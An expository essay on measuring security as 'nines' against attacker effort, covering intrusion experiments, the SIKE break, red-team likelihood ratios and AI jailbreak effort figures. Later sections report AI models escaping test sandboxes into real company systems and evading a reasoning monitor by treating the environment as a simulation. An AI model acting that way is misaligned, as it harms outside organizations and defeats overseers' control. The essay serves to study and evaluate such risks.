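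The two tendencies might roughly cancel, and Littlewood and colleagues accept a constant hazard as a possible approximation. They also suggest that an owner who faces a long succession of small attacks from many people might reasonably treat the hazard as constant over the attackers' combined effort. But if the hazard is constant and the attackers are independent, 1,000 people working one day each are as dangerous as one person working 1,000 days. Littlewood and colleagues question whether that is reasonable, and the list of ideas suggests that it often isn't. If everyone starts with the same obvious idea, the second person's day adds nothing to the first's, and nobody gets as far as trying the thousandth idea.

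### Probabilities for people who make choices

It may seem wrong to write P(E > e) at all, because attackers decide what to do, and a decision isn't random like a coin toss.

Littlewood and colleagues answer that a probability can express what a particular person doesn't know. An owner who knew every flaw in the system would still be uncertain which attacks were coming, while the attacker knows which attacks are coming but is uncertain what they will do to the system. Because the two lack different information, they should usually give different probabilities to the same breach, and neither needs to treat the other as a random device. Littlewood and colleagues hold that such subjective probabilities are no less scientific than long-run frequencies.

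They also suggest a way to correct an owner's estimates. In a security test, an observer who saw everything would count every breach, including those the owner missed. If the owner's count was much lower, the owner would learn that their view of the system was too optimistic and could adjust later estimates. This correction works only if the test resembles future attacks.

The reply refutes the claim that probability has no meaning here, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate accurate. Two well-informed owners could differ by several nines without either reasoning badly. Unlike a worn bearing, an attacker may also react to what the owner does about the estimate. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, expected "complex feedback" between attackers and owners as each side's experience changed its behavior. If an owner stops guarding a door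 because an attack there seems unlikely, an attack there becomes more likely.

### Students who broke into a network

Experiments can investigate whether the hazard rises or falls. Olovsson and colleagues, including Littlewood and Brocklehurst, ran a pilot in which students attacked a Unix network of 22 workstations and a file server while other people kept using it. The researchers wanted 10 to 15 attackers and chose final-year engineering students who worked with computers in their spare time. Each attacker had an ordinary user account and physical access to the workstations, but not to the server. Nobody planted any flaws, and the system administrator kept up the usual light monitoring. The researchers thought there was a substantial risk that nobody would get in.

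The researchers who ran the pilot knew of no earlier experiment of this kind, and treated it mainly as a trial of the method. One of their questions was how to combine an attacker's skill, hours and money into a single measure of effort. They expected this to be easier to answer than how the effort needed for a breach is distributed, or how an attacker's rewards build up. They chose students of similar skill, which made the results easier to evaluate but meant that the pilot couldn't show how much skill matters.

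*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers have little chance of success, and an early breach is mostly luck. Their chance is considerably higher in the standard attack phase, then drops again in the innovative phase. A companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), describes one experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while researchers continuously recorded what they did.

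During the standard attack phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, as they would under a constant hazard. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional reliability methods might apply. The result supports treating attacks statistically, but only during this middle phase. Over all three phases, the hazard rises and then falls, so both tendencies that Littlewood and colleagues described seem to be present.

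The limits of this finding matter most for well-defended systems. An owner who has blocked the standard attacks needs to know about the innovative phase, when successes are rare and there is least data. The experiments also used students attacking systems they could break into. This was sensible because fitting a model requires data on breaches, and Littlewood and colleagues had advised starting with systems of modest security. But a constant rate of success for students on a university network is weak evidence about professionals attacking a bank.

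### Three ways to measure effort

Cryptographers measure effort in bits. A system has n bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2ⁿ basic operations. If an n-bit key is chosen at random and the attacker can only guess, trying 2ᵏ keys succeeds with probability 2^(k−n), so each bit of margin (n − k) adds about 0.3 nines. A 128-bit key has 14.4 nines against 2⁸⁰ guesses, which would take a million machines about 38 years at a billion guesses a second each.

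Those nines hold only if guessing is the best attack. SHA-1 computes short fingerprints of files, and its designers intended that finding two files with the same fingerprint would take about 2⁸⁰ operations. In 2005, Wang, Yin and Yu published a method that needed about 2⁶⁹, or roughly 2,000 times fewer. Bits measure how much computation the best published attack needs, but they don't measure the probability that somebody will find a better one or the effort needed to steal the key.

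The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying products such as smart cards, cover a wider range of attacks but measure them more crudely. Evaluators rate the "attack potential" an attack requires by adding points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. In version 3.1 of the general evaluation method, an attack scores 18, which counts as "moderate", if it takes one expert (6 points) up to a month (4) with restricted information (3), easy access (1) and specialized equipment (4). Scores from 20 to 24 are "high", and a product meets the most demanding level if evaluators find no usable attack that scores below 25.

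The points set by convention how much skill is worth how much time, which Olovsson and colleagues hoped to determine by experiment. An attack rated 20 isn't necessarily twice as hard as one rated 10, and no formula turns the points into a probability. Still, they are closer to R(e) than the ratings that Littlewood and colleagues criticized in 1993, which described a system's safeguards rather than what it would take to defeat them.

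When AISI's testers attack a model's safeguards, they record how many hours of expert work they need to develop a universal jailbreak. The figures in the table come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by Davies, the head of AISI's red team, and OpenAI's April 2026 safety documentation for GPT-5.5.

| Source | Model and type of misuse | Expert effort |
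|---|---|---|
| AISI | Earlier of two models released six months apart, biological | 10 minutes |
| AISI | Later of the two, biological | Over 7 hours |
| Davies | One model, biological | About 5 hours |
| Davies | The same model, other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | 6 hours |

By the end of 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the hours of effort required differed by a factor of about 40. Counting successes alone would have rated all those systems the same. A single figure is also a poor summary of a whole model, because the effort varied by a factor of about 30 between types of request on the same system. After the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour result therefore applies to the version AISI attacked,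 which may not be the one customers received.

Each figure is a single observation of E, which is too little to pin down its distribution. If the hazard were constant, one success after 7 hours would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average effort of anywhere from 1.9 to 277 hours. Comparing the two models is more informative. If both had the same constant hazard, the later model would take at least 40 times as long to break as the earlier one in only 1 of 41 such pairs. The testers' methods also suggest that the later model was harder to break, because they exploited a publicly known weakness in the earlier model but had to invent a new jailbreak for the later one. In Jonsson and Olovsson's terms, the later model's defenders had moved the attack from the standard phase to the innovative phase.

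AISI had needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. FAR.AI measured the same kind of effort in dollars. It found a first universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the two models where it found none, it put the cost above $14,200. That lower limit applies only to a systematic search through basic attacks, and a skilled person might find a jailbreak for less.

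An hour of expert work also achieves more as attackers' tools improve. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The cost of breaking into computer networks has fallen even faster. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected to withstand every model released in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, with a median run of about 15 hours and $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that the network had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so $168 isn't the price of breaking into a guarded company. But a measurement of effort needs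 a date as well as a unit, because an attack that nobody can buy now may be cheap within months.

### From effort to nines per year

Owners usually want to know the chance of a breach this year, but R(e) alone doesn't give it. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the calculation needs two random processes, one describing how breaches depend on effort and the other how effort arrives over time.

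Suppose that campaigns against a system start at random, with an average of μ a year, that each spends effort e, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance of at least one successful campaign in a year is then

1 − e^(−μ × (1 − R(e)))

where the first e on the right is the mathematical constant 2.718 and the e in brackets is effort. Take a system with a constant hazard and an average effort to breach of 10,000 expert hours, and send it 20 campaigns a year.

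| Hours per campaign | Chance that one campaign succeeds | Chance of a breach in the year | Nines per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 500 | 4.9% | 62% | 0.2 |

The system and its security function are the same in both rows. If the owner thinks the two kinds of year are equally likely, the chance of a breach is 32%, or 0.5 nines. Averaging the nines would give 1.1, which is far too optimistic because nearly all the risk comes from the bad year.

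The number of attackers and their budgets are hard to estimate, partly because they depend on what a breach is worth. Littlewood and colleagues treat the expected reward as deciding whether an attacker will make the effort at all. If the payment company starts handling ten times as much money, it may have fewer nines of security per year even though its software hasn't changed. The number of attackers also depends on other companies' defenses. FAR.AI notes that someone whose request one model refuses can take it to another, so a competitor with weak defenses may draw attackers away, and they may come back if those defenses improve.

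Several models estimate parts of this calculation. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, estimate the expected time to compromise a component from its known, visible vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill. They used the model to help compare an industrial control system before and after its owners added security measures. The estimate assumes an attacker is already at work and doesn't cover how many attackers there will be. Daughtrey calculates the probability of a successful attack by multiplying the probabilities that the attacker has the necessary knowledge, skills, resources and motivation. This works only if each probability is conditional on the attacker having the earlier factors. An attacker with a large budget is also more likely to have the skills, so multiplying the four as if they were independent could make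 a dangerous attacker look very rare.

Daughtrey regards measuring absolute security risk as a distant and perhaps unattainable goal, and expects comparisons between risks to be more useful. Littlewood and colleagues prefer to state security for a given amount of attacker effort, because that describes the system rather than the attackers it happens to meet. A system's owner can do the same by claiming two nines against a 200-hour campaign by outside experts, and separately estimating how many such campaigns to expect. The claim of two nines may still be right even if that estimate is wrong.

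### What Vassilev's proof covers

Some people doubt that any number of nines makes sense for an AI system, because a determined attacker can always get through. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a proof in May 2026 that seems to support them. As NIST summarizes it, no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof extends the reasoning Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to show that a system with a finite number of rules has limits on what it can prove. A developer can add a rule against each new prompt, but the longer list is still finite, so some other prompt will get past it.

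The result concerns AI systems that take prompts and rely on a fixed, finite set of guardrails. It can matter only for systems that answer some requests, since nobody can trick a system that refuses everything. It establishes that a successful prompt exists, but not how many there are or how hard it is to find one, and NIST states that it gives attackers no recipe.

The proof concerns the security function R(e) as effort e grows without limit. If the guardrails never change and retries are free, an attacker who could try every possible prompt would eventually find one that works, so R(e) would fall to zero. An attacker who could try every key would also break a 128-bit key, yet such a key has 14.4 nines against 2⁸⁰ guesses. A system that is certain to fall to unlimited effort can still have many nines against any budget that a real attacker has.

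The proof therefore rules out claiming perfect robustness, but not claiming four nines against a particular campaign. Vassilev advises continually searching for new adversarial prompts, updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, so that finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have. In the cases for which AISI and OpenAI have published hours, this still took no more than about one working day of an expert's time.

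## What a history without known breaches shows

Few owners have measured how many hours or dollars it would take to breach their systems. Nearly all have a history, though, and many argue from it that a system that has run for ten years without a break-in must be secure.

A clean record is a history with no known breach, though it may include breaches that nobody noticed. An untested record is a clean record with no evidence that capable attackers seriously tried. The payment company from the opening example might have a clean record after ten years of fending off thieves every week. A village choir's membership list might also have a clean record, but an untested one, because perhaps no capable attacker has ever wanted it.

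The absence of evidence for something is stronger evidence that it isn't there the more likely the evidence was to turn up if it were. Someone who looks round a living room and sees no elephant has excellent evidence that there isn't one, but seeing no flea is only slight evidence that there are no fleas. A clean security record is therefore some evidence of security, though not the proof that owners are inclined to see in it. Skeptics often reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which goes too far because it treats the record as no evidence at all.

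### From weakness to known breach

The likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change the odds that a system is weak. It is the probability of the observation if the system is weak, divided by its probability if the system is strong. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more the observation supports the conclusion that the system is strong.

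A weak system gets a known breach in a given year only if all of these happen:

- capable attackers try (probability a)
- they succeed (s)
- somebody notices (d)
- the news reaches whoever is judging the system (r)

Each probability is conditional on the ones before it. If we assume for simplicity that nobody ever breaches a strong system, the likelihood ratio of one clean year is

1 − a × s × d × r

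Suppose an owner thinks a system is equally likely to be weak or strong. A serious attack has a 20% chance of occurring in any year, an attack on a weak system succeeds 80% of the time, and the owner notices half of all breaches. The owner is also the one judging the system, so r is 1. A weak system then has a 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8% chance of a known breach in a year, so a year without one has a likelihood ratio of 0.92. After such a year, the probability that the system is weak falls from 50% to 0.92 / 1.92, or 48%. If attack and detection were both certain, the ratio would be 0.2 and the probability would fall to 17%.

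| Conditions | Chance of a known breach in a year, if weak | Probability of weakness after 1 clean year | After 10 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of attack each year, 50% detection | 8% | 48% | 30% |
| 20% chance of attack each year, certain detection | 16% | 46% | 15% |
| Certain attack each year, 50% detection | 40% | 38% | 0.6% |
| Certain attack each year, certain detection | 80% | 17% | 1 in 10 million |
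| 80% chance that nobody ever attacks this kind of system, otherwise an attack every year; 50% detection | 8% | 48% | 44% |

The top and bottom rows are identical after one year but far apart after ten. In the top row, each year brings a new 20% chance of attack, so a weak system becomes increasingly likely to have been breached. In the bottom row, the owner is unsure whether this is a kind of system that anyone attacks. If it isn't, every year will be clean whether or not the system is weak. The probability of weakness therefore never falls below 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%, however many clean years follow. Tao's example of workers who always succeed or always fail posed the same problem.

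The very low figures in the table are somewhat suspect because they assume that each year's attack has an independent 80% chance of success. If one attack fails for a lasting reason, such as attackers all using the same unsuitable tool, the next year's attack will probably fail too.

An outsider learns less than the owner does. If the owner would publish only half of the breaches it notices, a customer who relies on published news should move from 50% to 49% after a clean year. This customer lacks what the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls "epistemic coverage", a term that *The epistemology of absence-based inference* presents. "I would have heard" is a good argument only for people who have coverage of a subject, which roughly means that the sources they rely on would have told them if something had happened.

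Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that missing evidence counts against a hypothesis only when finding it was highly likely. Scientists who study the distant past rarely expect to find any particular trace, but they argue from missing traces anyway. Brewer defends the practice because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. The likelihood ratio already meets part of this objection, since the absence of a known breach shifts the odds a little even when the chance of one was only 8%. But Brewer's account also suggests that a weak record is better used as a starting point for investigation. An owner with ten years without a known breach could check whether the logs would have captured an intrusion and whether anyone tried, and would probably learn more from that than from an eleventh such year.

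### Records chosen for their luck

Suppose a vendor has built 20 products by the same method, and its brochure mentions one that has gone ten years without a known breach. If all 20 were weak, with the 8% yearly chance of a known breach from the example, each would have a 43% chance of going ten years without one, and at least one product almost certainly would. The vendor could have printed the same brochure whether its method was good or bad, so the brochure is almost no evidence about the method.

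The decade without known breaches is still evidence about the product itself. But a buyer who shortlists the product because of that record, and then cites the record as a further reason to trust it, is counting the same evidence twice.

### Safe because strong, or safe because ignored

Owners may care less about whether a system is weak than about whether somebody will breach it next year. The same ten years without a known breach can support very different conclusions about the two.

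Before the system has any track record, the chance of a breach in the coming year, noticed or not, is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8%, or 1.1 nines. If attacks arrive independently, ten years without a known breach lower that chance to 4.8%, or 1.3 nines, a gain of 0.2 nines.

In the bottom row of the table, a weak system that people attacked every year would almost certainly have had a known breach by now. So if this system is weak, it is almost certainly one that nobody attacks, and the chance of a breach next year is about 0.05%, or 3.3 nines. After a decade without a known breach, the forecast is more than two nines higher, but the owner's view of the system's strength has hardly changed.

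Those nines last only while attackers remain uninterested. If attackers are certain to turn up next year, the chance of a breach is 0.44 × 0.8, or about 36%, which leaves 0.4 nines. The choir's list would face that risk if a celebrity joined. So a clean record can justify a forecast for the same system under the same conditions, and an insurer might reasonably price a policy on it, but it can't justify a forecast under a new threat model.

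### Breaches that nobody noticed

The worked example assumed a 50% detection rate. Real rates are hard to measure because someone other than the victim has to count the unnoticed breaches, and intruders rarely disclose them.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open in some of the test environments. In six runs, models got into the real systems of three organizations, one of them a security company. The earliest of these intrusions happened in April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July 2026. Anthropic was able to contact two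 of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic keeps transcripts of what its models do, so it could act as the all-seeing observer that Littlewood and colleagues imagined. With only two cases, both missed, the exact zero-failure formula still allows a detection rate as high as 78% at 95% confidence. But the cases show that defenders can sincerely report no sign of an intrusion and be wrong for months.

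In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that its own first search had also missed an incident, the fourth, from January 2026, because it overlooked a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million of them to a closer review, and found no further case as serious. The scan found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it can detect incidents of this kind. But four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%, and the people who designed the scan already knew what those four looked like.

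The number of nines these counts imply depends on the denominator. Three incidents in 141,006 runs would be 4.7 nines per run, while four incidents in 481 million transcripts would be 8.1 nines per transcript. The second figure is higher only because the wider search included a lot of material where this kind of incident was unlikely, much of it unrelated to hacking.

Detection also varies with the type of breach. When Anthropic tried new monitoring tools on the first three incidents, those that review a model's written reasoning after the fact caught two but would have missed the other, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation. A single detection rate, such as 67%, would hide the possibility that an attacker who behaves like the model in the missed case goes unnoticed every time.

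Comparing two companies' incident records can therefore be misleading about which is more secure. One company may report three incidents because it keeps good logs, while another reports none because it keeps hardly any.

### A sandbox that held until it didn't

OpenAI's isolated test environment had no known breaches until July 2026. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that models under test there had found and used a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the internet, and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the environment as "highly isolated" and called the incident unprecedented.

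OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dates a model's first unintended internet access to 26 May. The security alert that led OpenAI to uncover the incident came 54 days later, on 19 July. An internal team had seen instances of forbidden internet access in late May, and an outage on 4 July had led the security team to remove exposed credentials and rebuild the affected service. The leaders handling that outage didn't know the significance of what the internal team had seen. So "somebody notices" involves two steps, since the person who sees the odd event also has to report it to someone who understands what it means.

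Hugging Face did better, because its own staff and software detected the intrusion. It disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the activity to its own models. In a third case, an OpenAI model attacked a real website during a test, and OpenAI learned of it only when the outside firm running the test reported it on 29 July.

The sandbox was close to untested against a stronger model on harder tasks, because its earlier record came mostly from models that were less able to escape, working on tasks that gave them less reason to try. The model mainly responsible for the escape was a new and highly capable research prototype. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and 93% of the problems that the escaping models discussed with one another came from those 198.

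### SIKE's clean decade

Cryptography offers cleaner examples, because designers publish their methods and invite everyone to attack them. SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, was meant to withstand quantum computers. It was based on a mathematical problem that Jao and De Feo introduced in 2011.

Ten years later, Costello, a member of the SIKE team who admitted to bias, defended SIKE on its record in *The Case for SIKE*. The first section, "A decade unscathed", reviewed the famous hard problems of public-key cryptography and found that nearly all had lost security in their first ten years. For example, a 1988 paper reduced the computation needed to attack the problem behind the 1978 McEliece system by a factor of 2¹¹. SIKE's problem had lost no security. Researchers had even concluded that it was harder than first thought, and the team had shrunk SIKE's keys accordingly. To the complaint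 that SIKE was too new, Costello answered that a problem should be judged by how long attackers have gone without making progress on it, rather than by its age.

In July 2022, SIKE advanced to the fourth round of a competition run by NIST. Within weeks, Castryck and Decru broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core, as they report in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. In Costello's table, the most efficient attack previously known on that version needed 2¹¹⁷ operations and more memory than exists in the world. An hour on one core is roughly 2⁴³ operations.

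Ten years without a known breach doesn't justify much confidence. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a system that has survived for time t₀ has a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of surviving for a further time t. After ten years, the chance of surviving one more is therefore 91%, or about one nine, and even that figure assumes a steady stream of attackers.

Costello's paper also gives a reason to think that few capable attackers tried to break SIKE. Costello guesses that orders of magnitude more people could sketch the main rival problem, which is based on lattices, than could sketch SIKE's, and treats this as an obstacle to adoption. It also weakens the argument from the decade without a known break, because a capable attacker is less likely to have tried if few people understand the problem well enough to attack it.

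Costello quotes the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who counted only three of the competition's 26 second-round entries that had lost no security since it began: SIKE, Classic McEliece and SPHINCS+. Bernstein added that SIKE was frighteningly new. With 26 entries, a few may show no losses just by chance, so selection matters here as well.

One reading of this history is that a record with no successful attacks can be worse evidence of security than a record with a few partial ones. The attacks that weakened McEliece showed that capable people were working on it, and it was still a serious candidate four decades later. SIKE had no such partial attacks on its record, so it was harder to tell whether it was strong or had just received little study. But two systems don't establish a rule, and many schemes that were slightly weakened were later broken completely.

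### When stronger attackers arrive

A record without known breaches also loses value when attackers improve. Like a repair, a new kind of attacker is a reason to restart the count of years without a known breach, but only in part, because the earlier years still show that the flaws earlier attackers looked for are probably absent.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's researchers had used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method then under review by NIST. According to CyberScoop, the attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. For a key with 128 bits of strength, that would leave 64 bits and reduce the work needed for an attack by a factor of 2⁶⁴. No system in use was affected, and HAWK's designers withdrew it from the NIST competition.

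On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four more papers, this time on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST had already adopted ML-KEM as a standard for setting up shared keys and ML-DSA as one for digital signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. An internal Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that beats earlier methods on very large versions of these problems. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, concluded that at the sizes the standards use, the new method needs far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical.

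The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports the panel's estimate that the attack would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. Trying every possible 128-bit key takes a 39-digit number of guesses.

ML-KEM's record is therefore better tested than before, because a capable attacker worked on it without finding a usable attack. Even so, Anthropic said that its long-term confidence in the standards' mathematics had fallen somewhat. Both reactions make sense, because the lack of a practical attack in the November results suggests that ML-KEM is strong, while the unexpected theoretical attack makes it more likely that there are further weaknesses to find. The panel expects improvements to the attack, and nobody yet knows whether they could ever make it work against the sizes in use.

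ML-KEM differs from SIKE mostly in how much warning its users have had. SIKE went from no known progress toward a break to an attack that took an hour on one core. ML-KEM's users have learned of a possible line of attack while it still requires far too much computation to be practical, and can prepare to change methods. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel advises continuing to move to the new standards but combining schemes built on different mathematics.

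### When public scrutiny earns trust

SIKE's designers published everything, and competent people did study it. So when does long scrutiny justify confidence? The links suggest where to look.

People need a reason to attack a system and enough understanding to do it well. Costello's paper announced $55,000 in prizes for breaking small versions of SIKE. Prizes make it more likely that somebody tries, but they help less if only a handful of people know the mathematics.

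Whether a breach becomes known also depends on whether the attacker has a reason to disclose it. Academic cryptographers do, because breaking a system builds their reputation, but criminals and intelligence services have good reason to keep quiet. The public record therefore mostly covers attackers who publish. If the best attackers don't, a system could be broken and still have no known breaches.

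Failed attempts are informative too, but few people publish them. A cryptographer who spends six months on a scheme and finds nothing usually writes about something else, and outsiders can't tell those six months from six months in which nobody looked. The Free Press Journal article argues that AI labs will need to share what they tried, what resisted and how much effort each attempt took. Readers could then measure a system's history in something closer to attacker effort than calendar years, and could distinguish a year in which ten teams tried and failed from one in which nobody tried.

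Twenty years of failed attacks on a mathematical problem are no evidence about the security of a new program that relies on it. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), Bernstein points out that cryptographers mostly analyze a method's specification, whereas users depend on software. Many real compromises come from programming faults that nobody could find by studying the specification.

In at least one case, a failure to find bugs in software deserves considerable weight. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular machine, and mistakes in the translation can introduce faults that the programmer never wrote. *The HACMS program* reports that Csmith, John Regehr's research tool, found 325 bugs in various compilers by testing them with randomly generated programs. One of those compilers was CompCert, much of which its developers had mathematically proved correct. Csmith found bugs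 in an unproved part of CompCert and in its description of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, it had found none in the middle stage of translation, where every other compiler tested had bugs.

The tool's results on the other compilers make this persuasive. They show that it could find that kind of bug, so it had a good chance of finding such bugs in CompCert if they were there. SIKE's decade without a known break included no comparable test, because nobody could say how often the same experts, with the same effort, would find a flaw of that depth in a scheme known to have one. The CompCert result still covers only the faults that random programs expose, and an attacker may look for others.

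### Warnings that no record can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, extends this criticism from people who claim security to people who warn of insecurity, and finds that it applies more strongly to many of their claims.

Herley argues that one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because the next attack may always succeed. So nobody can refute the statement "this system is insecure" by observation. Nor can anyone refute "you are not secure unless you do X", since that would require showing that a system without X is secure. A single breach of a system with X, however, would refute the claim "X is enough to make you secure".

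For fifteen years, Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer without incident. By standard advice, such a password is unsafe. There are only about 309 million of them, which is few for a fast computer guessing offline. The fifteen years don't refute the advice, because its defender can always answer that the attack hasn't come yet. By the likelihood argument, the fifteen years are also weak evidence that the password is safe, since it may be that nobody tried to guess it or that the retailer limited the guesses.

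The practical harm is that precautions accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify removing one. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that claims about security should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. This works well for claims that a defense is sufficient, as in the case of SIKE. But Herley argues that claims that a measure is necessary never meet a counterexample, so they never get corrected.

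Herley cites a calculation that using a different random 40-bit password for each of 100 accounts, as users are advised to, means remembering 4,525 random bits, which is like memorizing the first 1,362 digits of pi. Each rule is sufficient against some attack, but treating them all as necessary produces a list that nobody can follow, and no evidence shows which rules to drop. In a survey that Herley cites, 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice mattered most.

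Weaker claims can also be hard to disprove. If the advice is only that a measure improves security, and a study finds no difference between people who use it and people who don't, a defender of the advice can say that the measure is a backup, like a lifeboat, which makes no difference to passengers until the ship sinks. The attack may also be too rare for the study to detect. If it hits one user in a million each year, then by the rule of three, people using the measure would have to go about three million user-years without a case before the data even begin to suggest that it works.

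These excuses are sometimes correct, so Herley doesn't conclude that the measures are useless. Whoever recommends a measure can prevent such excuses by stating in advance the conditions under which it should make a visible difference. If those conditions occur and the difference doesn't appear, the claim was wrong. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" doesn't work as a condition, because the measure's defender can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

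Herley's proof applies to predictions with no deadline. If a warning gives a date and a probability, a history without known breaches can be evidence against it. Suppose a consultant tells the payment company that it has an 80% chance of a known breach within a year, while the company's own engineers put the chance at 8%, and the directors think each side equally likely to be right. If the year passes without a known breach, the probability that the consultant was right falls from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.92), or 18%. If the consultant had said only that a breach was coming, the directors would have learned nothing about the warning from that year.

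## What a failed attack campaign is worth

An owner can hire attackers instead of waiting for real ones. This removes one doubt about a clean record, because the owner knows that somebody capable tried. The payment company's red team attacked for a month and failed. By the zero-failure bound, that single failed campaign supports only 0.02 nines, but the bound doesn't account for the team's skill. Failure by a team that gets into nearly every weak system it attacks is much stronger evidence that the system is secure than failure by a team that rarely gets into anything.

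### The likelihood ratio of a failed campaign

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much more. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign breaks a weak system, and q₀ the chance that the same campaign breaks an acceptable one. A weak system survives n independent campaigns with probability (1 − q₁)ⁿ, and an acceptable system survives them with probability (1 − q₀)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio of n failed campaigns is therefore

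[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The earlier calculation for clean records set q₀ to zero, which assumes that nobody ever breaches a strong system. Kaur drops that assumption, and this matters a great deal. The table compares two red teams that each break 90% of weak systems. One breaks 10% of acceptable systems and the other breaks 85%. The client initially thinks the system is equally likely to be weak or acceptable.

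| Failed campaigns | Chance that the system is weak, if q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 | Chance that the system is weak, if q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 31% |
| 5 | 1 in 59,000 | 12% |

A team that breaks 85% of acceptable systems rarely fails against anything, so its failures are nearly as likely to come from bad luck as from a good defense. Five failed campaigns by this team are weaker evidence of security than one by the other team. If a red team advertises a 90% success rate, its clients also need to know how often it breaks acceptable systems.

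A discriminating team can also provide evidence with less testing than a benchmark, a fixed list of prompts that AI developers often use to test a model. Suppose a weak model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to match one failed campaign by the team with q₀ = 0.1.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If wrongly trusting a weak system is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, Kaur's rule is to go ahead once the odds that the system is weak are no more than 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, that takes three failed campaigns by the team with q₀ = 0.1, or twelve by the team with q₀ = 0.85.

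After five failures by the better team, the client can be almost certain that the system is acceptable. But "acceptable" here means a one in ten chance of falling to the next such campaign, which is one nine, and further failures can't raise that figure while the client considers only two possibilities, weak and acceptable. A client who wants three nines per campaign has to set q₀ at 0.001. It then takes 77 failed campaigns just to halve the odds that the system has only two nines (q₁ = 0.01). Red teams are good at ruling out a system that most competent attackers could break, but poor at telling the higher nines apart.

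Kaur chose the rates in these examples to illustrate the formula rather than measuring them. He claims no mathematical novelty, since the result for benchmarks is a special case of the zero-failure bound. The paper's contribution is a list of the quantities that somebody would have to measure.

### Why a hundred probes are one trial

In the formula, n is the number of campaigns. Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert, each chosen in light of the last, as one trial. Raising a probability to the power n is valid only for independent trials, and an expert who misunderstands the system at the first probe may repeat the mistake in the other 99. A second trial requires starting again with no shared notes and a different operator, or a different random seed if the attacker is a program. Counting each of the hundred probes as a trial would lower the zero-failure bound from 95% to 3%, and Kaur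 thinks this is the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the framework to their own advantage.

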